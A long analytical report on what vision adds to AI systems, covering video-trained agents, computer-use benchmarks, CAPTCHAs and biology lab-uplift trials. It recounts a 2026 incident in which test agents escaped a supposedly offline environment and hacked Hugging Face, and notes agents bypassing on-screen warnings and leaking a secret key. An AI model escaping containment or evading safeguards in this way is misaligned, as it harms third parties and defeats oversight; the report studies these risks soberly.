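$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

where $T$ is the end of the clip, so it can look ahead. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. The imitator has to act before it knows what happens next, so it sees only the frames up to the present. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

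$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{a}_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $\hat{a}_t$ is the action that the inverse dynamics model inferred and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the imitator gives to it. In other words, the imitator learns to expect whatever the player did.

After this training alone, the model could chop down trees, turn the wood into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 1,000 actions. OpenAI then let it practise with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which takes good players more than 20 minutes to make. In ten-minute games, it found diamonds about 20% of the time and made the pickaxe 2.5% of the time. A model that practised with the same rewards but had watched no video got almost nowhere. Pressing keys at random almost never produces the first few items, so there was hardly any success to reinforce.

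The method needs little labelled data. Baker and colleagues found that 100 hours of contractor recordings were enough to train a usable inverse dynamics model. Once that model is trained, improving the AI's skill requires only more unlabelled video.

### Recordings of computer screens

Minecraft is convenient because everyone plays it with the same keys. Office software is also used with the same keys by everyone, and people have uploaded huge numbers of tutorials for it. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) applies the Minecraft method to 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One model finds when the person clicked, scrolled or typed, and another works out where they clicked or what they typed. This produced 1.52 million steps without anyone labelling the tutorials by hand.

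On OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks on a working desktop computer, the resulting agent succeeded 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the same model without the tutorials. That's a large relative gain, but the agent still failed about five tasks out of six, and many errors in reading a tutorial would carry over into its training.

Standard Intelligence, a small American company, used far more data for FDM-1, a model it announced in February 2026. The company says it trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, then used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. It presented demonstrations, including work in 3D design software, but these don't show how often the system fails, so it is hard to tell how much the extra video helped.

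### World models and robot arms

A video of a person picking up a cup doesn't contain the commands a robot would need to do the same with a metal gripper. One solution is to train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. The robot can then choose an action by trying out possible ones in the model before it moves.

The best-known recent example is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained in two stages. They first hid parts of more than a million hours of Internet video and trained the model to predict an abstract description of each missing part, without details like the exact texture of leaves. They then froze this model and trained a predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. This data had no labels for what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

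The system receives a picture of the desired result. It considers many short sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, makes the first movement of the best sequence, and looks again. The team tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't supplied any of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement. It was sensitive to the camera's position, and for longer tasks people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

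Tong and colleagues tested how much of this ability comes from general video by training a model to predict what a wheeled robot would see after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of robot recordings improved the model's route planning more than adding another 50 billion tokens of robot recordings did. In a further experiment with 200 billion tokens in total, performance stopped improving once robot recordings made up about 1% of the data.

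The model didn't learn everything from the video, because it processed every image with a vision encoder that other researchers had already trained on captioned pictures. The result still agrees with those from V-JEPA 2 and Minecraft. In all three cases, most of the learning came from plentiful video that nobody had prepared for the purpose, and a small amount of specialised data connected that learning to actions.

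None of these robots does anything delicate. *EgoScale* (2026), a study led by Nvidia researchers, comes closer. It trained a system for a robot hand with 22 moving joints on 20,854 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, with estimates of how the wearer's hands moved. Pretraining on these videos raised average success by 54% over no pretraining, and the error in predicting hand movements fell predictably as the researchers added hours of video. The hand movements had to be visible and reasonably easy to reconstruct. Video shows a finger's position much better than the force it applies.

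Video generators offer more evidence of what models can learn from video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video it produced solved the problem. On small, five-by-five mazes, at least one of ten videos showed a correct path in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for the previous version. Veo 3 did poorly on visual puzzles that involved reflecting or rotating a shape. Google hasn't said how many hours of video Veo 3 was trained on. The system is also closed, and a language model rewrites the user's instructions, so some of the reasoning might happen in text. However, the researchers found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the key tasks from the picture.

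### How much video there is

The Internet holds a lot more video than any of these projects used. YouTube has said for years that people upload more than 500 hours of video to it every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. The million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2 would be less than half a per cent of that.

Comparing this with text requires some assumption about how many tokens a frame is worth. Take one frame a second, as Tong and colleagues did, and the 256 tokens per frame of the typical design described earlier. A year of uploads is then

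$$2.63 \times 10^{8} \times 3600 \times 256 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 240 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the entire stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all up at some point between 2026 and 2032. On this count, YouTube adds nearly as much every year as people have ever written in public.

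However, most of those tokens repeat one another. A lecturer standing at a board looks much the same from one second to the next. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small vision-language model kept its accuracy on questions about images after 90% of the visual tokens were removed, as long as the removal was selective (33.7%, compared with 33.2% before). If video is equally redundant, a year of uploads is worth about 24 trillion tokens. That is still a large amount of data, but it includes duplicates, slideshows and videos that a developer has no right to use.

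It is less clear that video can replace text. Tong and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to the coming shortage of text, but in their results, training on video left language ability about the same. In *More Than Seeing*, images didn't improve the prediction of ordinary text either. A developer who has run out of text can keep training on video and should expect the model to get better at vision, navigation and control, but there's little sign so far that it would get much better at chemistry or law. Tong and colleagues also report that vision needs more data than language for the same increase in model size, so some of the apparent surplus of video would go toward learning to see.

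The exception is speech. If people talk at 150 words a minute through all of those 263 million hours, the transcripts would contain about 2.4 trillion words. That's an upper limit, since many videos have no speech. Still, some of what developers gain from video will be ordinary text, which a model could learn without seeing the images.

### Learning from lectures

Current models can extract information from a teaching video that a user shows them. This is the input channel, since the model's weights don't change, but it gives some idea of what training on the same video could extract. The usual test is Video-MMMU, which Hu, Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. It has 900 questions about 300 educational videos in six subjects. Some questions test whether the model can identify what the video showed, some test understanding, and some require applying the method to a new problem.

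At publication, human experts scored 74.4% and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 65.8%. Within a year, OpenAI and Google both reported scores above the human experts', with 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

A high score doesn't prove that a model learned from the video, since it may have known the subject already. For the questions about applying a method, Hu and colleagues therefore also asked each question before the video and measured

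$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

After watching the videos, people achieved 33% of the possible improvement in their scores, GPT-4o achieved 16% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest total score but learned less from watching than GPT-4o did. OpenAI and Google announced only total scores for their newer models, and much of the rise since then may come from better knowledge of the subjects. The videos are also mostly lectures, where slides and speech carry the content, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could watch a titration and notice that someone has opened the tap too far.

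### Which dangerous abilities this bears on

These studies give little reason to expect training on pictures to have a large effect on abilities that depend on written knowledge, such as recalling a synthesis route or finding a flaw in a program. Scores for academic knowledge and predictions of ordinary text barely changed. This indirectly supports OpenAI's 2023 footnote, although the footnote was about accepting images in use. However, no study here tested hazardous knowledge, the largest of the carefully matched models had only 3 billion active parameters, and an average over 15 tests could easily hide a gain on some narrow subject where the important information is in diagrams.

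The evidence is much stronger for operating software. Screen recordings show the user's actions almost in full, only a small set of them needs labels, and the method has worked outside games. An agent that learns this way could pick up procedures that no manual describes. The danger depends on the procedures, because an agent could learn to break into a network from recordings as well as it could learn to fill in a spreadsheet.

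Robots are at an earlier stage, and a system that drops a third of the boxes it handles won't be able to culture a pathogen. The small amount of specialised data the robot experiments needed matters more for risk, because some developers try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. If general video supplies most of a skill and the last 1% of the data supplies the rest, a filter that catches 95% of the relevant videos might not achieve much. Tong and colleagues found that a little specialised data was enough for steering a wheeled robot, but that task is easy, and the result may not hold for tasks that need a steady hand.

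People worry most that a model could pick up tacit knowledge by watching thousands of hours of laboratory work, then tell a novice what to do with their hands. None of the work above tests this. The robot systems learned to move but can't explain what they do, and the models that answer in words learned from still images or were tested mostly on lectures. The closest evidence is the lack of improvement in physical common sense, which counts somewhat against the worry, but those models never had to predict a moving scene. A proper test would involve training two large models on the same text, also training one on video of skilled manual work, and checking whether that model gives better written advice.

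## Using computer screens made for people

The model that learned from YouTube tutorials was a computer-use agent, an AI that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It completed about one task in six on OSWorld-Verified. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the same test, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). These agents depend on sight more obviously than chatbots do, so they are a good test of OpenAI's claim that image input leaves "system interaction" unchanged.

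### Looking, acting and looking again

*OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop programs, describes how such agents usually work. Software takes a screenshot and gives it to the model along with the user's instruction. The model works out what to do next, finds the button or text box it needs, and outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of steps.

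*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) puts the loop into mathematical form. In simpler notation, one round of it is

$$S' = F(S, A), \qquad Y = G(S'), \qquad A' = M(C, Y)$$

The agent's action $A$ changes the computer's state from $S$ to $S'$, and $F$ is whatever the computer does in response. The agent then receives feedback $Y$ about the new state. From $Y$ and the context $C$, the model $M$ picks the next action $A'$, usually with some randomness. The same equations describe an agent that types commands into a terminal, where $Y$ is the text reply, often with a code showing whether the command worked. For a screen agent, $Y$ is a grid of pixels, and the agent has to judge from the image whether its click did anything.

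The model can misjudge where an item is on the screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. The screen can also change while the model is thinking. In *OpenComputer*, one step took GPT-5.4 about 16 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 21. One OSWorld 2.0 task has a pop-up that drifts across a hotel-booking page, and agents click where its close button used to be.

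Looking at the screen again doesn't always reveal a mistake. For example, two words in one spreadsheet cell look much like two words in neighbouring cells. *OpenComputer* compared two automatic judges with human judgements of 120 finished runs. An AI that examined the screenshots agreed with the people on 95 runs, while a program that read the software's internal state agreed on 113.

Even a low error rate is a problem in a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 50 steps is

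$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task. If it had a 98% chance of getting each step right, it would finish a task of that length about once in 600 attempts.

Real agents can undo some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, its chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$\left(1 - e(1-r)\right)^n$$

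With $e$ = 0.02 and $r$ = 0.8, that gives 82% over 50 steps and 28% over 318. Repairing four out of five errors has the same effect as making one fifth as many. Models seem to have room to improve at this, since those in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing mistakes.

### Two OSWorlds and two kinds of score

According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the original OSWorld has 369 tasks. They take a person a median of about two minutes each. A program checks the final state of the computer and marks each task as passed or failed. High scores on OSWorld don't always carry over to other software. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 68.3% on the tasks in *OpenComputer*, but a small open model, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, dropped from 52.3% to 5.7%.

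OSWorld 2.0, which the XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, collects receipts from an email account, matches them with bank charges, and deals with a new email that arrives partway through. If the documents conflict, it should ask the user before submitting anything.

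Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, the full completion score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% of the partial credit for that task and no credit for completing it.

The headline scores are easy to misread. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June paper, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for Astra in September is also a partial score, so it should be compared with the 54.8%. Even that comparison is inexact, because OpenAI used a later release of the test and only the tasks that work without the Internet.

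Two companies publish newer results. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, runs the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and Steel.dev collects scores that developers publish themselves.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
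| Claude Opus 5, one run | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic changed some tasks and grading) | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon (offline tasks) | not given | 69.2% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline tasks) | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

The two runs of Claude Opus 5 scored 13 points apart at the same effort setting, and the leaderboard gives no reason for the difference. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases have different tasks and grading, so the order of the models near the top means little. But even the lower Opus 5 run completed 50% more tasks than the best model in June.

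In the June paper, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents failed mostly because they forgot instructions, ignored messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. These failures had little to do with vision, and an agent that worked entirely in text could fail in the same ways.

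Sight still explains part of it. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. The paper attributes this to tasks that need quick reactions or a careful look at the result, such as closing the moving pop-up or checking an edited video.

Some agents also did damage while doing their tasks. One published a project with a secret key still in it. Another found that the disk had 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled it. These seem to be careless mistakes, and newer models may make fewer of them. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of misbehaviour during computer use, where lower is better, Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4%.

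### Software that only has a screen

Programs can often control other programs through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the developer provides. A text model can use an API, but as *Surfer 2* (2025) points out, a lot of software has none, and a model can then control it only through the screen.

*OpenComputer* gives a rough idea of how much software this affects. To compare screen agents with command-line agents, its developers kept only the applications whose tasks suited a command line. That left 14 of 33 applications and 343 of 1,000 tasks. They didn't choose the 33 to represent all software, so the proportion is only suggestive.

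Sight also helps when meaning depends on layout. A drawing program's file may list two boxes and an arrow, but someone may have to look at the picture to tell whether the arrow joins the boxes. *OpenComputer* excluded 17 tasks from its test because a program couldn't reliably check details like this. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 45 of the 108 tasks call for visual or spatial precision.

Sight may let an agent get past CAPTCHAs. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI used public collections of these puzzles to measure how often the model picked the right answer from five options. It also checked a sample of early users' requests to see how common CAPTCHA-solving was. OpenAI classed the test under cybersecurity because a general solver that anyone could use would let automated programs past a security measure.

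Choosing from five answers is easier than solving a live puzzle, which may require dragging a slider or clicking things in order. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of interactive puzzle, and the best agents trailed people by 53.3 percentage points. Agents have since become much better at finding and clicking things, so the result is weak evidence that these puzzles still protect websites.

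### Replacing the picture with text

Operating systems and browsers produce a text description of the screen for blind people who use screen readers. This description, called the accessibility tree, is a structured list of the buttons, text boxes and other items on display. An agent can work from the tree instead of a screenshot, so we can remove the screenshot and measure what changes, a test called an ablation.

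*HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers administrative work in healthcare, found that agents with the tree generally beat agents with screenshots. *EntWorld* (2026) found the same overall for business software, although agents with both did best. It attributes the weaker results with screenshots either to information missing from them or to models misreading them, though both could be true. *OpenGCUA* (2026) gives the example of a button that may or may not be enabled. The tree can include this information directly, whereas a model with a screenshot has to infer it from the button's appearance.

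But somebody has to write the descriptions. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined screens from collections that developers use to build these agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that should have had a description had none, and for input controls the figure was 73%. This somewhat overstates the problem, because some of the unlabelled elements are probably decorations. *Tactile* (2026) adds that trees can be out of date or misleading. In *EntWorld*, the tree alone was particularly inadequate for old business software.

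So a text description can be better than a screenshot when it exists and is accurate. Many programs don't have one, and an AI can operate those only by sight, and even then badly. This is probably why test developers still favour pictures. For example, *OS-Omni* (2026) supports both but uses only screenshots for its main results.

### Replacing the screen with commands

One can also take away the screen altogether and give the agent a command line. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, built 440 tasks in 18 applications that an agent could attempt either way, with the same goal, starting point and scoring. Three models tried both:

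| Model | Screen only | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

A stronger model, GPT-5.5, reached 48.2% with commands, still below GPT-5.4 with a screen.

Sight alone doesn't explain this result, because the command-line agents had to use a ready-made set of commands and couldn't write their own programs. Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. When Zhou and colleagues filled in missing commands, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used information from the scoring program to decide what to add, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what an agent would manage unaided. Still, much of the screen's advantage came from the applications' developers, who had built a button for nearly everything.

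Even on visual design tasks, where one would expect sight to matter, the best command-line agent scored 54.9% and the best screen agent 47.1%. Many of these tasks involved diagrams, which the software stores as lists of shapes, labels and connectors, and editing such a list is easier than dragging boxes around.

*OpenComputer* gave its command-line agent more freedom by letting it write scripts. On the 343 tasks that suited both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% with the screen, taking 622 seconds a task, and 67.2% without it, taking 141 seconds. The two studies aren't independent, because Zhou and colleagues started from *OpenComputer*'s tasks. Together they suggest that sight makes an agent slightly more reliable where good commands exist and much more reliable where they don't, but also considerably slower.

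Agents often avoid the screen when they can work another way. *OSWorld 2.0* tests models on tasks in ordinary desktop software and gave every model screenshots, but GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, APIs or files. Across runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. This is worrying because software shows many of its warnings and confirmation boxes on the screen, and an agent that edits the underlying file doesn't see them. An agent that does look at the screen faces other dangers, including text that an attacker has put there to mislead it.

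### What the July 2026 intrusion required

In the most serious known case of AI agents breaking into computers without permission in 2026, the agents made hardly any use of images. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no Internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

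OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion step by step. The agents worked with code, files, network requests and stolen or exposed login details, and coordinated by leaving each other written notes. An image comes up once, in a side branch of the attack, where agents received some data as a picture and recovered it by character recognition or by decoding the pixels. Ordinary software can do both, so this didn't require a model with sight. The agents gained control of Hugging Face's servers separately, through software flaws.

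We therefore have good evidence that AI agents can do serious harm on their own without looking at anything. But at least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepts images, and nobody has shown that a model trained only on text could have done the same. It seems likely that one could, because training on images changed general ability little in the matched experiments described earlier. Those experiments used far smaller models, though, and didn't test hacking.

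The setting also favoured text. OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems and a command line, so anyone would have typed commands. Sight might have mattered a great deal if the agents had needed to get into an old accounting system through its login page.

The same pattern appears outside that test environment. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the benchmarks it reports are nearly all work on code: turning software flaws into working attacks and reconstructing how a program works without its source code. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* also argues that command-line actions are far more consequential and harder to reverse than clicks. Removing a model's image input would therefore not address the main source of catastrophic hacking risk.

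### "System interaction" three years on

OpenAI's 2023 card doesn't define the "system interaction" that image input supposedly leaves unchanged. If it means the ability to severely damage other computer systems, the claim that image input doesn't change it has held up fairly well. The July intrusion relied on text, and so do the hacking tests that worry OpenAI most.

If the statement refers to the range of systems an AI can operate, it is wrong about today's agents. Sight lets them use programs that have no API and no usable text description, and attempt puzzles meant to exclude them. The card itself warned about the puzzles. OpenAI could reasonably reply that GPT-4V only answered questions about still pictures and couldn't control a mouse. In that case, the statement described one product in 2023 and stopped applying once developers let models with sight control a mouse and keyboard.

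None of the benchmarks here measures harm, so the size of the added risk is a matter of judgement. I expect it to show up mainly in fraud, fake accounts and tampering with records, where the target is a website or an office program and the attacker used to need a person to do the clicking. Some organisations have an old payment system that is hard to automate only because nobody built an API for it. They may not have thought of this as a security measure, but they are losing its protection as AI becomes able to use the same screens as people.

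## Guiding hands-on laboratory work

An AI that can see a screen can operate the computer itself, but in a laboratory it usually needs a person's hands, so sight matters there mostly if it makes the AI a better teacher. Biology is the test case because someone who wants to make a biological weapon may find written instructions much easier to get than the skill to follow them.

Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biology has no equivalent, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The starting materials occur in nature and the equipment is common, so skill is one of the main barriers left. Much of this skill is tacit. According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, it includes muscle memory and sense memory, and people learn it through hands-on mentorship.

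A mentor demonstrates a technique, then watches the learner try it and points out mistakes. Online videos already provide the demonstration. Revill and Jefferson, writing about bioterrorism, argue that information and communications technology has made tacit knowledge somewhat less of a barrier. An AI with a camera could also correct the learner, which a recorded video can't do. It couldn't feel how hard the learner is pressing, and the learner would still need practice. The argument that sight raises biological risk therefore depends on how often novices fail because nobody tells them what they're doing wrong.

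### OpenAI's own version of the argument

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to test whether GPT-4o could help people with physical laboratory work. OpenAI's earlier tests had used written tasks. It said it was going further because carrying out an experiment is much harder than writing down the steps, and because a model that accepts speech and images could "potentially expedite learning". For example, a user who doesn't recognise the equipment could point a camera at it and ask questions instead of describing it in writing.

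Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that existing work hadn't assessed how multimodal models could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat. Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave a mild uplift in providing relevant information, but they excluded images and voice.

This is in tension with the GPT-4V footnote, which said less than a year earlier that image input made no meaningful difference to biological capabilities. The two statements concern different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if nobody had tested the question by July 2024, OpenAI can't have had much evidence for its answer in September 2023.

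### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos published a small pilot study in December 2025. While designing it, they had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that took video and speech, because they thought untrained people would respond better to those than to text. The volunteers generally found it distracting and relied on written instructions instead. The model's advice about equipment was also poor, and frequently included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one.

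The team switched to o1, a reasoning model, and encouraged the volunteers, who typed their questions, to use its "deep research" mode. That seemed to solve the problem. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a sighted assistant and a text-only one at the bench, and the text-only one seemed to work better. However, the observation was informal, and the team changed both the model and the kind of input. A model that reasoned as well as o1 and also had a camera might have done just as well or better.

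In the study, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce the precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had o1 and the Internet, and five had only the Internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

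Each person could try twice. The paper gives the final totals as four out of five with AI and three out of five without. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since the paper describes only two successes without AI, one on each attempt. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the AI's effect. The volunteers complained that reading o1's long answers slowed the work down.

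### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment by the research nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the Internet, and the other 76 to use the Internet alone. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

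The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked requests. Both groups received safety training but no training in techniques. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

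Active Site also gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and Internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning, or assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The trial had too few successes to support strong conclusions about the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the Internet group would complete it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

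AI seemed to help most with cell culture. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data don't rule out a small harm or a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

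AI has a much larger effect when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. An obvious explanation for the smaller effect in laboratory work is that a chatbot can't teach manual skill, and sight might help with that.

### Photographs and YouTube

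About 60% of the AI group sent at least one image to a model. The rest could have, since the study provided smartphones and everyone had taken a four-hour AI course that covered vision tools. Cell culture seems like a task where images would help, because people judge the health of cells partly by looking at them. But the number of images a participant uploaded didn't predict success at it. The odds ratio was 0.95 (P = 0.82), where 1 means no association. The 95% confidence interval, 0.59 to 1.52, is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction.

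We can't conclude from this that the images were useless, because participants chose whether to send them. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to photograph them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people use AI. Without images, half are skilled with their hands and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 50% of the time. Sending images raises anyone's chance by 10 percentage points. If 15 of the skilled people and 45 of the others send images, the senders succeed 67.5% of the time and the non-senders 76%. Images would appear to do harm even though they improved the chances of everyone who sent them. The bias could also go the other way if the most diligent participants sent the most pictures.

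The comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of sight either. Isolating it would require giving some people the same models with image input disabled, but everyone with AI could send images, so the trial measured the effect of adding AI to Internet access. We also can't infer much about a live feed from the figures on uploaded images.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach skills like keeping cells free of contamination better than text does. This supports the idea that people need to see laboratory work to learn it, but they can watch videos without AI. More than half of the Internet group succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or chatbot. Hong and colleagues note that this challenges the assumption that tacit skills would make the task hard for novices.

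An AI's sight would therefore raise the risk much only if it offered something that YouTube doesn't. The best candidate is correcting the user's mistakes, which the trial didn't measure.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the Internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Poor advice may explain the AI group's disappointment. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

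In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so about four in five appeared to have failed because of their work at the bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41% (12 out of 29), instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

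By a rough estimate from these figures, bad choices and bad bench work prevented a similar number of successes. If everyone who made the right choices had also done the bench work correctly, 29 would have succeeded. If all 60 had made the right choices but still succeeded at the bench 41% of the time, about 25 would have succeeded. The second estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at the bench. A camera wouldn't have helped with the choices, because DNA sequences are text.

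Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift. Some of that uplift would come from better advice in text rather than from sight.

Improving a model's written advice could also make sight more valuable, because more people would reach the stage where poor manual technique holds them back. Suppose a camera raised the success rate at the bench from 41% to 60%. If 29 people reached the bench with a workable plan, that would add about five successes. If all 60 did, it would add about 11. A test that shows little benefit from sight in one model may therefore underestimate the benefit in a later model that gives better advice.

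### A system that watches the bench

LabOS, from a team led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, tries to correct people's mistakes as they work, which a YouTube video can't do. A researcher wears smart glasses that send clips, typically 5 to 10 seconds long, to a server, where a vision-language model compares what the wearer is doing with a written procedure. The glasses then show the next step or a warning, for example if the wearer breaks sterile technique or waits too long. A robot arm can take over some repetitive steps, though so far only as a proof of concept.

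*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether existing models could guide laboratory work. Seven researchers recorded more than 200 videos of their own experiments, and experts marked the steps and mistakes in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four models tested at writing out the procedure shown in a video, scoring 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 5. Leading models scored only about 2 for identifying mistakes. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to models of the same generation, so even those who sent many images may not have received good advice about them.

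The LabOS team then trained its own models, starting from Alibaba's Qwen-VL. It combined its recordings with two existing collections of laboratory videos and used 80% of the material for training. The team first trained the models on videos paired with text, then had them produce several answers to each problem and gave higher rewards to answers that were more accurate, more detailed and more attentive to safety. The largest model detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos not used in training, and did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

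This looks like a large improvement from a modest amount of specialised video, much as in the robot experiments described earlier. The improvement may not carry over to other laboratories, though. Only seven people made the team's recordings, so the training and test videos probably share many people, rooms and machines.

Even 90% accuracy could be hard to work with. If a system checked every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and wrongly objected to 10% of correct actions, the wearer would get about 36 false warnings an hour. The accuracy figure doesn't show how often the system objects to correct actions. Too many interruptions could cancel out the benefit, especially for a novice who can't tell which warnings to ignore.

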